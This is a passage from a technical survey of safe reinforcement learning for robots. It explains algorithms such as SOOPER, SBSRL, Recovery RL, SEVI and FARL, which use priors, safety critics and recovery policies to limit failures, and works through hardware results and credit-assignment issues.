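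SafeOpt also ignores how a robot gets from one place to another. As Murali and colleagues explain, it can test any setting it considers safe, whatever it tested before. A robot exploring a yard needs a safe path to each new place and a safe path back. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, requires both. It also avoids Gaussian processes, whose computing time rises with the cube of the number of measurements, so that ten times the data takes about a thousand times as long to process. In tests on artificial grids and recorded Martian terrain, it found nearly three times as many safe places as a method based on Gaussian processes, with no safety violations. It needs a finite map and must know in advance where each movement leads, which a robot walking on loose ground does not know.

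### SOOPER: exploring until the budget runs short

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* extends the idea to neural-network policies and continuous movement. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a *prior policy*, $\hat\pi$, which is cautious but not very good at the task. The prior can come from a simulator or recordings. SOOPER also learns a model of the robot that predicts the next state, with an uncertainty $\sigma(s,a)$ for each prediction. In practice, the model is a group of neural networks, and $\sigma$ measures how much their predictions differ.

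The robot has a cost budget, $d$, for each episode. Before each action, SOOPER estimates what it would cost to take that action and then let the prior finish the episode:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma(s_k,a_k)\rVert\big) \,\middle|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right].$$

The term with $\lambda$, like SPiDR's penalty, makes the estimate pessimistic wherever the model is unsure. The new policy keeps control as long as

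$$c_{<t} + \gamma^{t}\,Q(s_t,a_t) < d ,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far. Otherwise the prior takes over and, in the version that the safety proof covers, keeps control until the episode ends.

Suppose the budget is 5 and the robot has already used 2. Ignoring the discount, a gentle turn followed by the prior has a predicted cost of 1.5 and an uncertainty charge of 1, which brings the total to 4.5, so the robot turns. A sharp turn has the same predicted cost but an uncertainty charge of 2, which brings the total to 5.5, so the prior takes over. The new policy can therefore enter places that the prior would avoid, if the prior could still get the robot out within the budget.

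The new policy practises inside the learned model, where breaking the limit does no harm. A practice run ends wherever the prior would take over on the real robot, and the policy then receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior would have earned from there. If the prior would earn 40 points and the new policy can safely earn 60, the new policy learns to avoid the takeover. In simulated experiments without these early endings, the policy got no signal that it was triggering the prior, and costs stayed high.

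SOOPER also adds a reward for exploring:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Big(\tilde r(s_t,a_t) + (\lambda_{\text{explore}}+\lambda_{\text{expand}})\,\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Big)\right],$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the practice runs. Uncertainty thus raises the estimated cost of an action and also makes it more attractive. The robot looks for unfamiliar states that it can afford to visit. Part of the bonus, $\lambda_{\text{expand}}$, is there because the best policy may not yet count as safe. To certify it, the robot may have to collect data in places where it earns little.

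A sudden switch between two controllers can jolt the robot. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, instead blend the two controllers' actions, giving the safe controller more weight as danger grows. Equal weights halve the random variation that the learner contributes to the robot's actions, so the robot also explores less near a limit. They tested this in simulation and on a physical cart with a balancing pole.

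### What SOOPER's theorems assume

SOOPER's safety theorem guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the early ones. This is stronger than a guarantee that covers only the finished policy, but it bounds only the expected cost, so it does not rule out every collision.

The proof assumes that the prior policy stays within the budget under every initially plausible model of the robot. From any state, the prior policy must also incur no more cost than the best permitted policy. The random disturbances must follow a normal distribution with constant variance, and the robot's movements, rewards and costs must change smoothly, at rates with known limits. The robot's true behaviour must also lie within the model's margin of error everywhere. This last condition matters most in practice, because the uncertainty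 penalty in $Q$ depends on it.

A second theorem bounds the regret after $N$ episodes:

$$R(N) \le \mathcal{O}\!\left(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\right),$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the robot and itself grows with $N$. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough, average regret shrinks towards zero. Earlier methods with safety guarantees often explored first and pursued reward later, so they could perform arbitrarily badly in the meantime.

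### Race cars learning on hardware

The SOOPER team tested the algorithm on a remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite delays in its controls and tracking cameras. The prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. The team repeated the training five times. By the end, the car earned about twice the prior policy's reward, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout learning.

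In another experiment, the team trained a prior on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, without using the simulator further. Over five more training runs, the car again improved and stayed within the limit.

These are hardware results from the learning phase, which few papers report. $F$ cannot be calculated from them because the team reported average costs rather than the number of collisions. The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so a collision at 2 metres per second had 100 times the cost of one at 0.2. The car could have touched the tyres gently several times and stayed within its cost limit. The comparisons with rival algorithms were in simulation, where only SOOPER met the limit in all five tasks.

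### Checking a policy against many possible robots

SOOPER's uncertainty charge can be too strict, since it allows for the worst case with a single penalty. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw $M$ different models of the robot, all consistent with the data, and require the policy to be safe in every one:

$$J_C(\pi, f^{m}) \le d - \Delta \qquad \text{for } m = 1,\dots,M .$$

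Here $f^m$ is one of the models, and $\Delta$ is a small margin that allows for the gap between the closest model and the real robot. Suppose the limit is 5 after subtracting this margin, and four models predict costs of 2, 3, 4 and 6. The policy fails because the prediction of 6 is over the limit, even though the average is 3.75.

SBSRL searches for the policy with the highest reward among those that are safe and pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty, so there is no exploration bonus to tune. If the most rewarding safe policy already meets that minimum, the requirement changes nothing. If no safe policy can meet it, the robot has little left to learn and exploration stops.

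The safety proof needs enough models for at least one to be close to the truth. Vignola and colleagues give the number as

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\!\big(1 - e^{-n(B^2/2+\phi)}\big)} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables, $B$ limits how far the robot can differ from the initial model, and $\phi$ grows as the match has to be closer. With $\delta = 0.05$, $B = 1$ and $\phi = 2$, two state variables require about 440 models and four require about 66,000. With 45, the number has 50 digits. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers.

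They too used a race car, controlled at 60 decisions per second, with observations of 45 numbers each. They replaced the sampled models with a group of neural networks first trained on recordings of real driving. In three training runs, the car improved on its prior and stayed within the cost limit.

SBSRL's guarantee covers only policies that the robot can reach through a continuous series of safe ones, so the robot may miss some good policies. For example, a quadruped might be stable at a slow walk and at a fast trot but fall at every speed between. If it starts with the walk, it might never discover the trot.

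### Too much caution

An overcautious starting point can prevent learning. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a learner that rejects any action whose expected risk exceeds a limit. If its initial belief puts a harmless action above that limit, it never tries the action, so it never corrects the belief. For example, if the limit is 1 per cent and the initial belief is equivalent to having seen two failures in 100 attempts, another 100 safe attempts would bring the estimate down to the limit, but the learner will not make the first one. With an accurate initial belief and a limit of 0.33 per cent, the simulated learner almost never entered an unsafe state and approached the best policy faster than in any other set-up.

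SOOPER can get stuck in a similar way. If the uncertainty penalty on the first action already exceeds the budget, the prior takes over at once in every episode, and the robot collects data only on what the prior does. Moderate caution did not cause this problem in a simulated navigation task, where SOOPER reached the best performance from each of three priors with different levels of caution. Replacing the prior with a hand-written command to brake kept the simulated robot safe, but it learned more slowly.

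### Wrong estimates of uncertainty

Underestimating uncertainty is more dangerous than overestimating it. Vignola and colleagues tested a version of their method that checked only the average model. It broke the safety limit in both simulated tasks and accumulated higher costs than the full method on the real car.

Like SPiDR's penalty, SOOPER's uncertainty penalty is close to zero where all the models make the same mistake. If the recordings contained no slippery patch, the models may all predict good grip on one, and the prior policy will not take over. Raising $\lambda$ does not help, because it multiplies a number already close to zero.

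A wrong smoothness limit has the same effect. In the earlier example, $L = 4$ implied that everything within two metres was safe. If the score can actually fall by 10 per metre, only the nearest 80 centimetres are safe. At the edge of a kerb or an open drain, the score can drop over almost no distance, so no useful value of $L$ exists.

### A robot that changes through wear

The proofs for CoLSafe-MDP, SOOPER and SBSRL assume that the robot and its surroundings stay the same. If they do, old measurements remain valid, and new ones can only narrow the range of possibilities. CoLSafe-MDP, for instance, keeps only the values that agree with every earlier estimate, so its safe area never shrinks.

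Wear breaks this assumption. Suppose early tests show that a foot's grip on a ramp is between 0.6 and 0.8, and the robot needs at least 0.55. The rubber wears down, the true grip falls to 0.5, and new tests give a range of 0.4 to 0.65. Only values between 0.6 and 0.65 fall in both ranges, so the ramp still counts as safe, although the robot will now slip on it.

A team could discard old measurements or widen their margins of error as they age. The safe area could then shrink, possibly leaving the robot outside it. The prior policy also needs new tests, because SOOPER depends on it whenever exploration becomes too risky.

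## Adding a controller that takes over before a failure

SOOPER needs a prior policy that can take over at any point and finish the episode safely, and many teams do not have one. A *recovery policy* is easier to build because it only has to steer the robot out of danger and then hand control back. For a quadruped, it might spread the feet and stand still.

### How a takeover works

The robot has two policies and a *safety critic*, a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a failure. Each decision has three steps:

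1. The task policy, which is still learning, proposes an action.
2. The safety critic estimates the risk of taking that action in the current state.
3. If the estimate is no higher than a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses a different one.

The critic checks the proposed action before the robot moves, so a dangerous proposal does no harm if the critic detects the danger and the recovery policy has a safe alternative. In the simplest version, the task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action that the critic accepts.

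The critic's estimate, $Q$, follows a recursive equation:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the robot has failed at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. $Q$ is 1 in a failure state. In any other state, it is $\gamma$ times the expected risk at the next step. With $\gamma = 1$, $Q$ would be the probability of failing at some point in the episode.

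Suppose a robot arm is pushing a cup that will fall off the table in three steps, and $\gamma = 0.8$. The calculation works backwards from the fall.

| Moment | Calculation | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| The cup has fallen | $c = 1$ | 1 |
| One step before | $0.8 \times 1$ | 0.8 |
| Two steps before | $0.8 \times 0.8$ | 0.64 |
| Three steps before | $0.8 \times 0.64$ | 0.512 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy would take over five steps before the fall, since $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$ and $0.8^6 \approx 0.26$.

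The warning comes later if the fall is uncertain. Suppose that two steps before the edge, the cup has a 50 per cent chance of catching on the tablecloth and stopping safely. The risk at that point is $0.8 \times (0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0) = 0.32$, and one step earlier it is $0.8 \times 0.32 = 0.256$. The recovery policy now has only two steps to save the cup.

In practice, $Q$ is a neural network that learns from recorded steps, each labeled as failure or no failure. Training shrinks the difference between the two sides of the equation. The estimate rises first for the step just before a recorded failure, and further training raises it for earlier steps.

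The records have to include failures. If $c$ is 0 in every record, an estimate of zero risk everywhere satisfies the equation exactly, and with that estimate the recovery policy never takes over.

### Choosing the threshold

If a critic checks 1,000 proposed actions and 20 of them would lead to a failure, a high threshold for taking over can miss some of those 20, while a low one can cause needless takeovers on some of the other 980.

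| Threshold | Dangerous actions blocked, out of 20 | Safe actions blocked, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 120 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 400 |

Even at the middle setting, 120 of the 136 takeovers are needless because dangerous actions are so rare. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 prevents seven more failures, if the recovery policy always succeeds, but adds 105 needless takeovers, or 15 for each failure prevented. If each takeover wastes a second, those 15 takeovers waste more time than a 12-second reset after a failure, but they are well worth it if the failure would have broken the arm.

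How early a threshold gives warning of a failure depends on the discount factor. On the robot arm in *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu used a threshold of 0.65 and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, so the estimate for a failure that is certain to happen exceeds the threshold 42 steps ahead, or about four seconds at the arm's ten decisions per second. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the same threshold would give a warning only one step ahead.

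The discount factor $\gamma$ can also be set too high. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) plotted its critic's estimates on maps of simulated mazes. With a higher $\gamma$, the estimated risk began to rise further from the walls, which gave earlier warning. When $\gamma$ was too high, the estimated risk spread over so much of the map that safe and unsafe places were hard to tell apart.

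### Recovery RL and Conservative Safety Critics

Several methods in use today go back to three papers from 2020. One of them, *Learning to be Safe*, trained a safety critic in advance and used it to restrict a simulated robot's actions while the robot learned new tasks. Another, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, added a separate recovery policy. In their method, Recovery RL, the critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded failures, then keep learning along with the task policy.

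The recovery policy chooses actions to minimise the critic's estimate. It can be a neural network, or a planner that searches a learned model for the action sequence with the lowest total risk. In one simulated task, a gripper had to lift one block from among several without toppling any. The planner did much better than the network on this task, perhaps because it could compensate for errors in the critic.

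Thananjeyan and colleagues also tested Recovery RL on hardware, using a da Vinci surgical robot, whose arms are delicate and expensive. Using camera images, the robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. To prepare the critic, the team steered the instrument towards obstacles and recorded 6,000 steps, 649 of which violated the safety rule. They then trained Recovery RL and two other methods three times each. Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the better of the other two.

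They also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when each violation happened. In the simulated block task, it was in control for more than 95 per cent of violations. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy took over too late or could not avoid it. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never in control when a violation happened, so the critic had missed the danger every time. A better recovery policy would therefore have helped in the block task, while the surgical robot needed a better critic.

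*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses no recovery policy. When the critic rejects an action, the algorithm draws another from the task policy. In practice, it draws up to 100 actions and uses the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none is below the threshold.

Their critic deliberately overestimates the risk of unfamiliar actions. During training it minimises

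$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{records}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big],$$

where $y$ is the right-hand side of the recursive equation. The squared term makes the estimates fit the records. The term with $\alpha$ lowers the estimate for recorded actions and raises it for actions that the current policy $\pi$ would choose. For a familiar action, the two effects roughly cancel. For an action that the policy favours but has seldom tried, little offsets the increase, so the action looks riskier than the data alone would suggest.

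In five simulated tasks, including a walking quadruped, this reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to half compared with earlier methods. Even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, quite a few failures still occurred early on because the critic was inaccurate. The rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that zero failures is "impossible" when a robot learns what a failure is only from its own experience.

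They also prove a bound on the probability that each new policy fails. One term in the bound is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ limits how much the policy can change in one update and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest resulting change in risk in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, this equals $140\,\epsilon_C$. A change in risk of one percentage point would add 1.4 to a bound on a probability, which makes the bound useless unless the critic's overestimation, which the formula subtracts, is large enough to compensate.

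### A quadruped that learned with four falls

A learned critic can also be too cautious. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the critic with hand-written limits. The robot was a 12.7 kg quadruped, the Unitree A1. The recovery policy took over if the robot's body was less than 20 or more than 30 centimetres above the ground, leaned more than about 15 degrees, moved sideways faster than 0.5 metres per second or rolled faster than about 29 degrees per second. On the real robot, the recovery policy was a conventional controller, tuned in simulation, that Yang and colleagues set to place the feet 63 per cent wider apart than usual.

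The robot learned three tasks on hardware: walking with less energy, walking with its feet close together like a model on a catwalk, and balancing on two diagonally opposite legs.

| Task | Falls | Minutes of training data | Total minutes on hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | 0 | 45 | 94 | 34 per cent less energy |
| Catwalk | 0 | 29 | 87 | Feet 41 per cent closer together |
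| Two-leg balance | 4 | 28 | 115 | Up to four jumps in a row, instead of one or two |

The paper reports fewer than five falls for two-leg balance, and Yang (2022) gives the exact number in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*. The total time includes walking back to the start after each episode but excludes battery changes. The robot learned the first two tasks from scratch. For two-leg balance, which needs more data, it started with a policy from a simulator.

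These are among the lowest fall counts for a legged robot learning on hardware, but the training was short. A robot that fell once every 15 minutes on average would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 45 minutes without a fall. During two-leg balance, the robot fell four times, an average of once every seven minutes of data.

The recovery policy was also often in control instead of the task policy. In the efficient-gait task, the recovery policy's share of the steps fell from 20 per cent to almost none as the robot learned. In two-leg balance, it fell only from 82.5 to 67.5 per cent, so the task policy controlled the robot for between 5 and 9 of the 28 minutes.

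Yang and colleagues did not run a full comparison on hardware, because with most of the other methods the robot fell before it had collected ten trajectories, enough for one policy update. Recovery RL collected them without a fall, but it learned slowly. During the first update of the catwalk task, the robot did not fall with either Recovery RL or Yang and colleagues' limits, but the recovery policy controlled 75.6 per cent of the steps with Recovery RL and 6.8 per cent with the limits. They had trained Recovery RL's critic in simulation on a policy whose goal was to fall, so the critic rejected many actions that were safe for a policy whose goal was to walk.

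Hand-written limits involve a trade-off similar to that of a critic's threshold. Yang and colleagues tightened the limits on sideways speed and roll in a simulated version of the catwalk task, with a 24-kg robot and 13,600 trajectories.

| Method | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of 0.5 (m/s and radians/s) | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| Limits of 0.375 | 313 | 141,488 | 1,525 |
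| Limits of 0.25 | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Halving the limits prevented only 18 per cent of the falls, doubled the use of the recovery policy and reduced the reward by more than half.

Changing when the task policy regained control worked better. Before handing back control, the simulated system used a simplified physics model to predict whether the task policy would soon break the limits again. The robot fell 551 times without this check and 204 times when the check looked 20 steps ahead, or about a third of a second, with almost the same reward. The check was too slow to compute on the real robot, so the recovery policy there kept control for one second each time. Cao and colleagues point out that researchers have paid relatively little attention to how a robot should switch between controllers, and that most systems still use an all-or-nothing switch.

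Yang and colleagues adjusted the limits on the real robot while it followed a random policy. Any falls during that stage would be in addition to the four in the table.

### SEVI: taking over when the estimate is unreliable

A critic's risk estimate can be low because an action is safe, or because the critic has hardly any data on it. Shithil and Liu designed SEVI to separate these cases. Its critic estimates both the risk of an action and the uncertainty of that estimate, and the recovery policy takes over if either is too high.

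For each action, the critic's network produces four numbers, $m$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. From these,

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)} .$$

$\nu$ measures the strength of the evidence behind the risk estimate. Suppose $m = -1$, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$. The predicted risk is 27 per cent, well below the robot arm's threshold of 65 per cent. If $\nu = 10$, the uncertainty is 0.05 and the arm carries out the action. If $\nu = 1$, the uncertainty is 0.5, above the uncertainty threshold of 0.45, and the recovery policy takes over. During training, a penalty on wrong estimates with strong evidence makes the network less likely to produce estimates with more certainty than the data support.

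Shithil and Liu checked whether the uncertainty reflects the amount of training data. They recorded 200 runs in which the arm got stuck between two ports on a circuit board, and trained critics on 20, 100 or all 200 of them. On 50 other recordings of the same failure, uncertainty was lower for critics trained on more runs.

The main hardware test was the USB task mentioned earlier. A Franka arm had to pick up a connector and plug it into a slot without entering forbidden areas of the circuit board or pressing too hard. The researchers ran three three-hour training sessions for each method and tested the final policy from each session 50 times.

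| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| No takeovers (SERL) | 56 | 71% |
| No takeovers, different learning algorithm (SAC) | 49 | 61% |
| No takeovers, penalty for unsafe events (SAC-C) | 37 | 70% |
| Takeovers with an ordinary critic | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI without uncertainty | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI | 15 | 83% |

SERL is the most direct comparison, because SEVI uses the same learning algorithm for its task policy. Takeovers with an ordinary critic reduced unsafe events by 38 per cent, and SEVI reduced them by 73 per cent.

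Takeovers alone may not explain the result. The method with a penalty and no takeovers had 37 unsafe events, only two more than takeovers with an ordinary critic, and the counts varied between sessions by more than that. Most of SEVI's advantage came from accounting for uncertainty when deciding whether to take over. All three takeover methods used the same recovery policy, so the improvement must come from when the takeovers happened.

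SEVI also learned to do the task better than the other methods. In one representative run, it reached 84 per cent success after 175 minutes and took 7.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 69 per cent and 11.4 seconds for the ordinary critic. This may be partly because takeovers change the data the task policy learns from.

These unsafe events were not necessarily catastrophes, since entering a forbidden area counted even if nothing broke. A continuous failure counted as one event. SEVI still had 15 events per session, or one every 12 minutes. That rate might be acceptable if the events involve a connector, but not if they involve contact with a person.

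SEVI's advantage over the ordinary critic was smaller in simulation. SEVI reduced unsafe events by 30 per cent in a task with stacked blocks and by 13 per cent in one where the arm had to place a nut on a peg. The simulated robots still had 154 unsafe events in the first task and 310 in the second.

SEVI's critic was also less reliable in unfamiliar surroundings, where an uncertainty estimate ought to help most. On the USB task, it detected 82 per cent of unsafe trajectories under normal conditions, but 57 per cent when the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. The ordinary critic detected 51 per cent under the changed conditions, so SEVI was only slightly better at catching failures there, though it raised far fewer false alarms.

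SEVI is also faster than a group of five critics, which can estimate uncertainty from their disagreement. SEVI checks an action in 2.6 milliseconds, while the group takes 8.2. The difference matters little on an arm that makes a decision every 100 milliseconds, but it could matter on a faster robot.

### FARL: predicting the failure with a world model

Li and colleagues use a world model as the critic in their method, FARL. Before an action, the model predicts the next few states, using the task policy's own choice of action at each one. It also predicts whether each step would be a failure, and FARL adds up the results:

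$$C_H = \sum_{k=0}^{H}\gamma^{k}\,\hat c_k ,$$

where $\hat c_k$ is the predicted failure $k$ steps ahead. Suppose a ball is rolling towards a boundary, and the model predicts values of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 for three steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total is $0 + 0.09 + 0.405 = 0.495$. If the threshold is 0.3, the recovery policy takes over.

This critic can account for changes in the task policy because each prediction uses the current version. The world model and the recovery policy stay fixed while the robot learns, since there are too few failures to update them reliably.

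Li and colleagues tested FARL on a Franka arm that pushed an object past a wall, pushed an object while a person moved a flower into its path, and kicked a ball on uneven turf. The arm already had a task policy from demonstrations. The 73.1 per cent reduction in failure time steps mentioned earlier is relative to the same learning algorithm without takeovers, over 50 training episodes per task.

FARL's reported 11.3 per cent improvement in performance matches the average gain over its own starting policies. By the same calculation, the method without takeovers improved by 15.0 per cent, though it started lower in all three tasks. FARL finished ahead in two tasks and slightly behind in the third. The results show that the arm could keep improving with takeovers, but not that takeovers made it learn faster.

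The team built FailureBench, a set of four simulated tasks in which a robot arm can lose or break objects. Each training run lasted a million steps. The comparison methods either replaced the world model with a critic like Recovery RL's or replaced the recovery policy with a planner.

| Simulated task | Failed episodes with FARL | With a Recovery RL critic | With a planner for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
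| Push within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Kick a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The world model helped most with the rolling ball, whose movement is hard to predict from a single estimate of risk. In the vase task, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Even the lowest count, 879 failed episodes, would be far too many for most real robots. The hardware runs were much shorter, so they do not show whether failures would accumulate the same way over a million real steps.

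A world model can also be wrong about failures, like the quadruped models that predicted almost no falls. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes measuring the model's prediction errors while the robot runs and adjusting the safety check to match. The method improved safety in simulation and on hardware, but it reacts to errors after they appear and gives no formal guarantee.

Another option is to predict survival directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains several critics to estimate whether a quadruped will stay up over the next short period, and combines their estimates pessimistically. If the risk is too high, the system changes the proposed action as little as possible instead of switching to another controller. In simulation, the robot had fewer catastrophic failures when it was pushed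 or the terrain changed.

### When a takeover is not enough

A takeover prevents a failure only if the critic detects the danger in time and the recovery policy then succeeds. If the probabilities are $q$ and $r$, the chance that a dangerous situation still ends in failure is

$$1 - qr .$$

If the critic detects a fraction $q = 0.82$ of dangers and the recovery policy prevents failure in a fraction $r = 0.9$ of those, about 26 per cent of dangers still end in failure. A perfect recovery policy would reduce this only to 18 per cent, because the critic would still miss the same dangers.

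This approach can fail if the recovery policy is unreliable. In *SafeExplorer*, the recovery policy for a simulated four-legged robot succeeded in only 70 to 91 per cent of attempts, and the robot fell 38,000 to 55,000 times with methods that relied on takeovers. For other simulated robots, the recovery policy succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time.

Both SEVI and FARL need examples of danger before the robot starts learning. For the USB task, Shithil and Liu recorded 200 recoveries from near-failures, as well as failures for training the critic. They used another 50 successful and 50 failed attempts to set the thresholds. For each of FARL's hardware tasks, people spent 30 to 60 minutes guiding the arm through successes, recoveries and deliberate failures. Collecting such examples is practical with a USB connector but much harder with a full-size humanoid. As with DROPJ, a full count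 of failures would include those from this preparation.

Neither method guarantees that the robot will not fail, and Shithil and Liu say so. Li and colleagues prove a theorem about FARL, but it concerns reward. It also assumes that the recovery policy nearly always chooses a safe action and that safe actions earn more than risky ones. A team would have to demonstrate on its own robot that the recovery policy is that reliable.

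## How takeovers change what the robot learns

Even a reliable recovery policy complicates learning, because the robot's records then contain the actions of two controllers. A standard update attributes all of those actions to the task policy.

### Credit for another controller's action

PPO and similar algorithms are *on-policy*, meaning that they learn only from actions chosen by the policy they are improving. They change its parameters $\theta$ in the direction

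$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; G_t\right],$$

where $G_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ onwards. An action becomes more likely if a lot of reward followed it.

Suppose an episode has two steps. First the task policy takes a long stride, which earns 2 points but tips the robot off balance. Then the recovery policy takes over and spreads the feet, which keeps the robot upright and earns 10 points. In that position, the task policy would have spread the feet only 20 per cent of the time. Otherwise it would have taken another stride, and the robot would have fallen and earned nothing.

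If the update treats spreading the feet as the task policy's own choice, it makes that choice more likely. With the usual logistic formula for two options, the derivative of the log probability is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, so the push is $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. The correct push is zero, because the recovery policy controls the robot in that position regardless of the task policy's probabilities. Here the error favors a good action, but if the recovery had failed and lost 10 points, the push would have been $-8$, making the task policy less likely to choose what may have been the best response available.

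The record could instead contain the action that the task policy proposed. A proposal to take another stride then gets credit for 10 points, although it would have caused a fall. That gives a push of $-2$ in 80 per cent of cases and $+8$ in the other 20 per cent, and the average is

$$0.8 \times (-2) + 0.2 \times 8 = 0 .$$

The errors cancel on average whenever the takeover depends only on the robot's state, though they make each update noisier. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, recommend this kind of record for on-policy algorithms, because it amounts to treating the safeguard as part of the robot's surroundings. *SafeExplorer* describes this record as a source of bias, but takeovers in its experiments depend only on the robot's state, so the errors cancel there too.

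### Why reweighting fails

Dejavu corrects for data from another policy with importance weights. For a recovery step, the weight would be

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^{\text{rec}}(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

Many recovery policies are deterministic, so they always give the same command in the same state, such as a knee angle of exactly 30 degrees. The task policy spreads its probability over a range of angles, with a density of perhaps 0.05 per degree near 30. The recovery policy puts all its probability on 30 degrees, so it has no density to divide by. The weight is therefore undefined, and capping large weights does not help.

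*SafeExplorer* also tested a recovery policy with some randomness, so that the importance weights were defined. On one simulated robot, a few enormous weights dominated, and the weighted recovery steps carried at most 0.5 per cent as much information as the same number of ordinary steps. On another, training on the recovery steps with weights capped at 10 earned 40 per cent less reward than leaving those steps out.

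*Off-policy* algorithms such as SAC can learn from other controllers' actions, but because many unsafe proposals lead to the same corrected action, the network that estimates future reward cannot learn which proposal was better. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing.

Cao and colleagues observed learning stall in this way on a simulated cart with a balancing pole. The safe controller held the cart at the centre, while the task was to hold it 0, 10 or 20 centimetres from there. With an all-or-nothing switch, takeovers became rarer at first. For the two off-centre targets, they stopped declining after about 20,000 steps, and the reward-estimating network's errors rose sharply. With blended actions, the safe controller's share of the action kept falling, and it also fell on the physical cart.

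### Counting only the steps the task policy chose

SafeExplorer keeps PPO but leaves the recovery steps out of the sum:

$$\nabla_\theta J^{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \mathbf{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{R}]\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; G_t\right].$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the safe region, where the task policy has control, and $J^{\text{mix}}$ is the return that the two controllers achieve together. The probability of an episode is a product of probabilities determined by the task policy, the recovery policy and the robot's physics. Only the task policy's probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the other terms have zero gradient when we differentiate the logarithm of the product. The calculation therefore doesn't need the recovery policy's probabilities, and the recovery policy can be deterministic.

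In the two-step example, the long stride still gets credit for all 12 points, since it led to them, and the second step contributes nothing.

The proof requires that whether a takeover happens depends only on the state. Recovery RL, SEVI and FARL check the proposed action, so the chance of a takeover depends on $\theta$, and the theorem does not cover these methods.

Three other parts complete the method.

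The recovery policy takes over when the robot's height and tilt leave a safe region around an upright pose. This region starts very small and grows steadily during training, so the task policy controls the robot in more and more situations.

**A formula for the value of a takeover.** If the recovery policy returns the robot to the safe region after $k$ steps, the algorithm sets the value of the state where the recovery policy took over to $\gamma^k$ times the estimated value of the state where it handed back control. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 20-step recovery to a state valued at 100 gives the takeover state a value of about 82. If the recovery fails, the takeover state's value is the discounted reward of the final step. Even with a perfect estimate at the handover, the formula is exact only if the robot and the recovery policy are both deterministic.

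**Imitation of successful recoveries.** An extra term makes the recovery policy's actions more likely in the task policy:

$$L = -\frac{\lambda}{N_{\text{rec}}}\sum_{t:\,s_t \notin \mathcal{R}} \sigma_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^{\text{rec}} \mid s_t),$$

where $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number of recovery steps, and $\sigma_t$ is 1 if that recovery returned the robot to the safe region and 0 if it ended in a fall. The task policy can thus learn to rescue itself without copying failed rescues. This term deliberately departs from the unbiased gradient, and its weight $\lambda$ is only 0.001.

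### Results on three simulated robots

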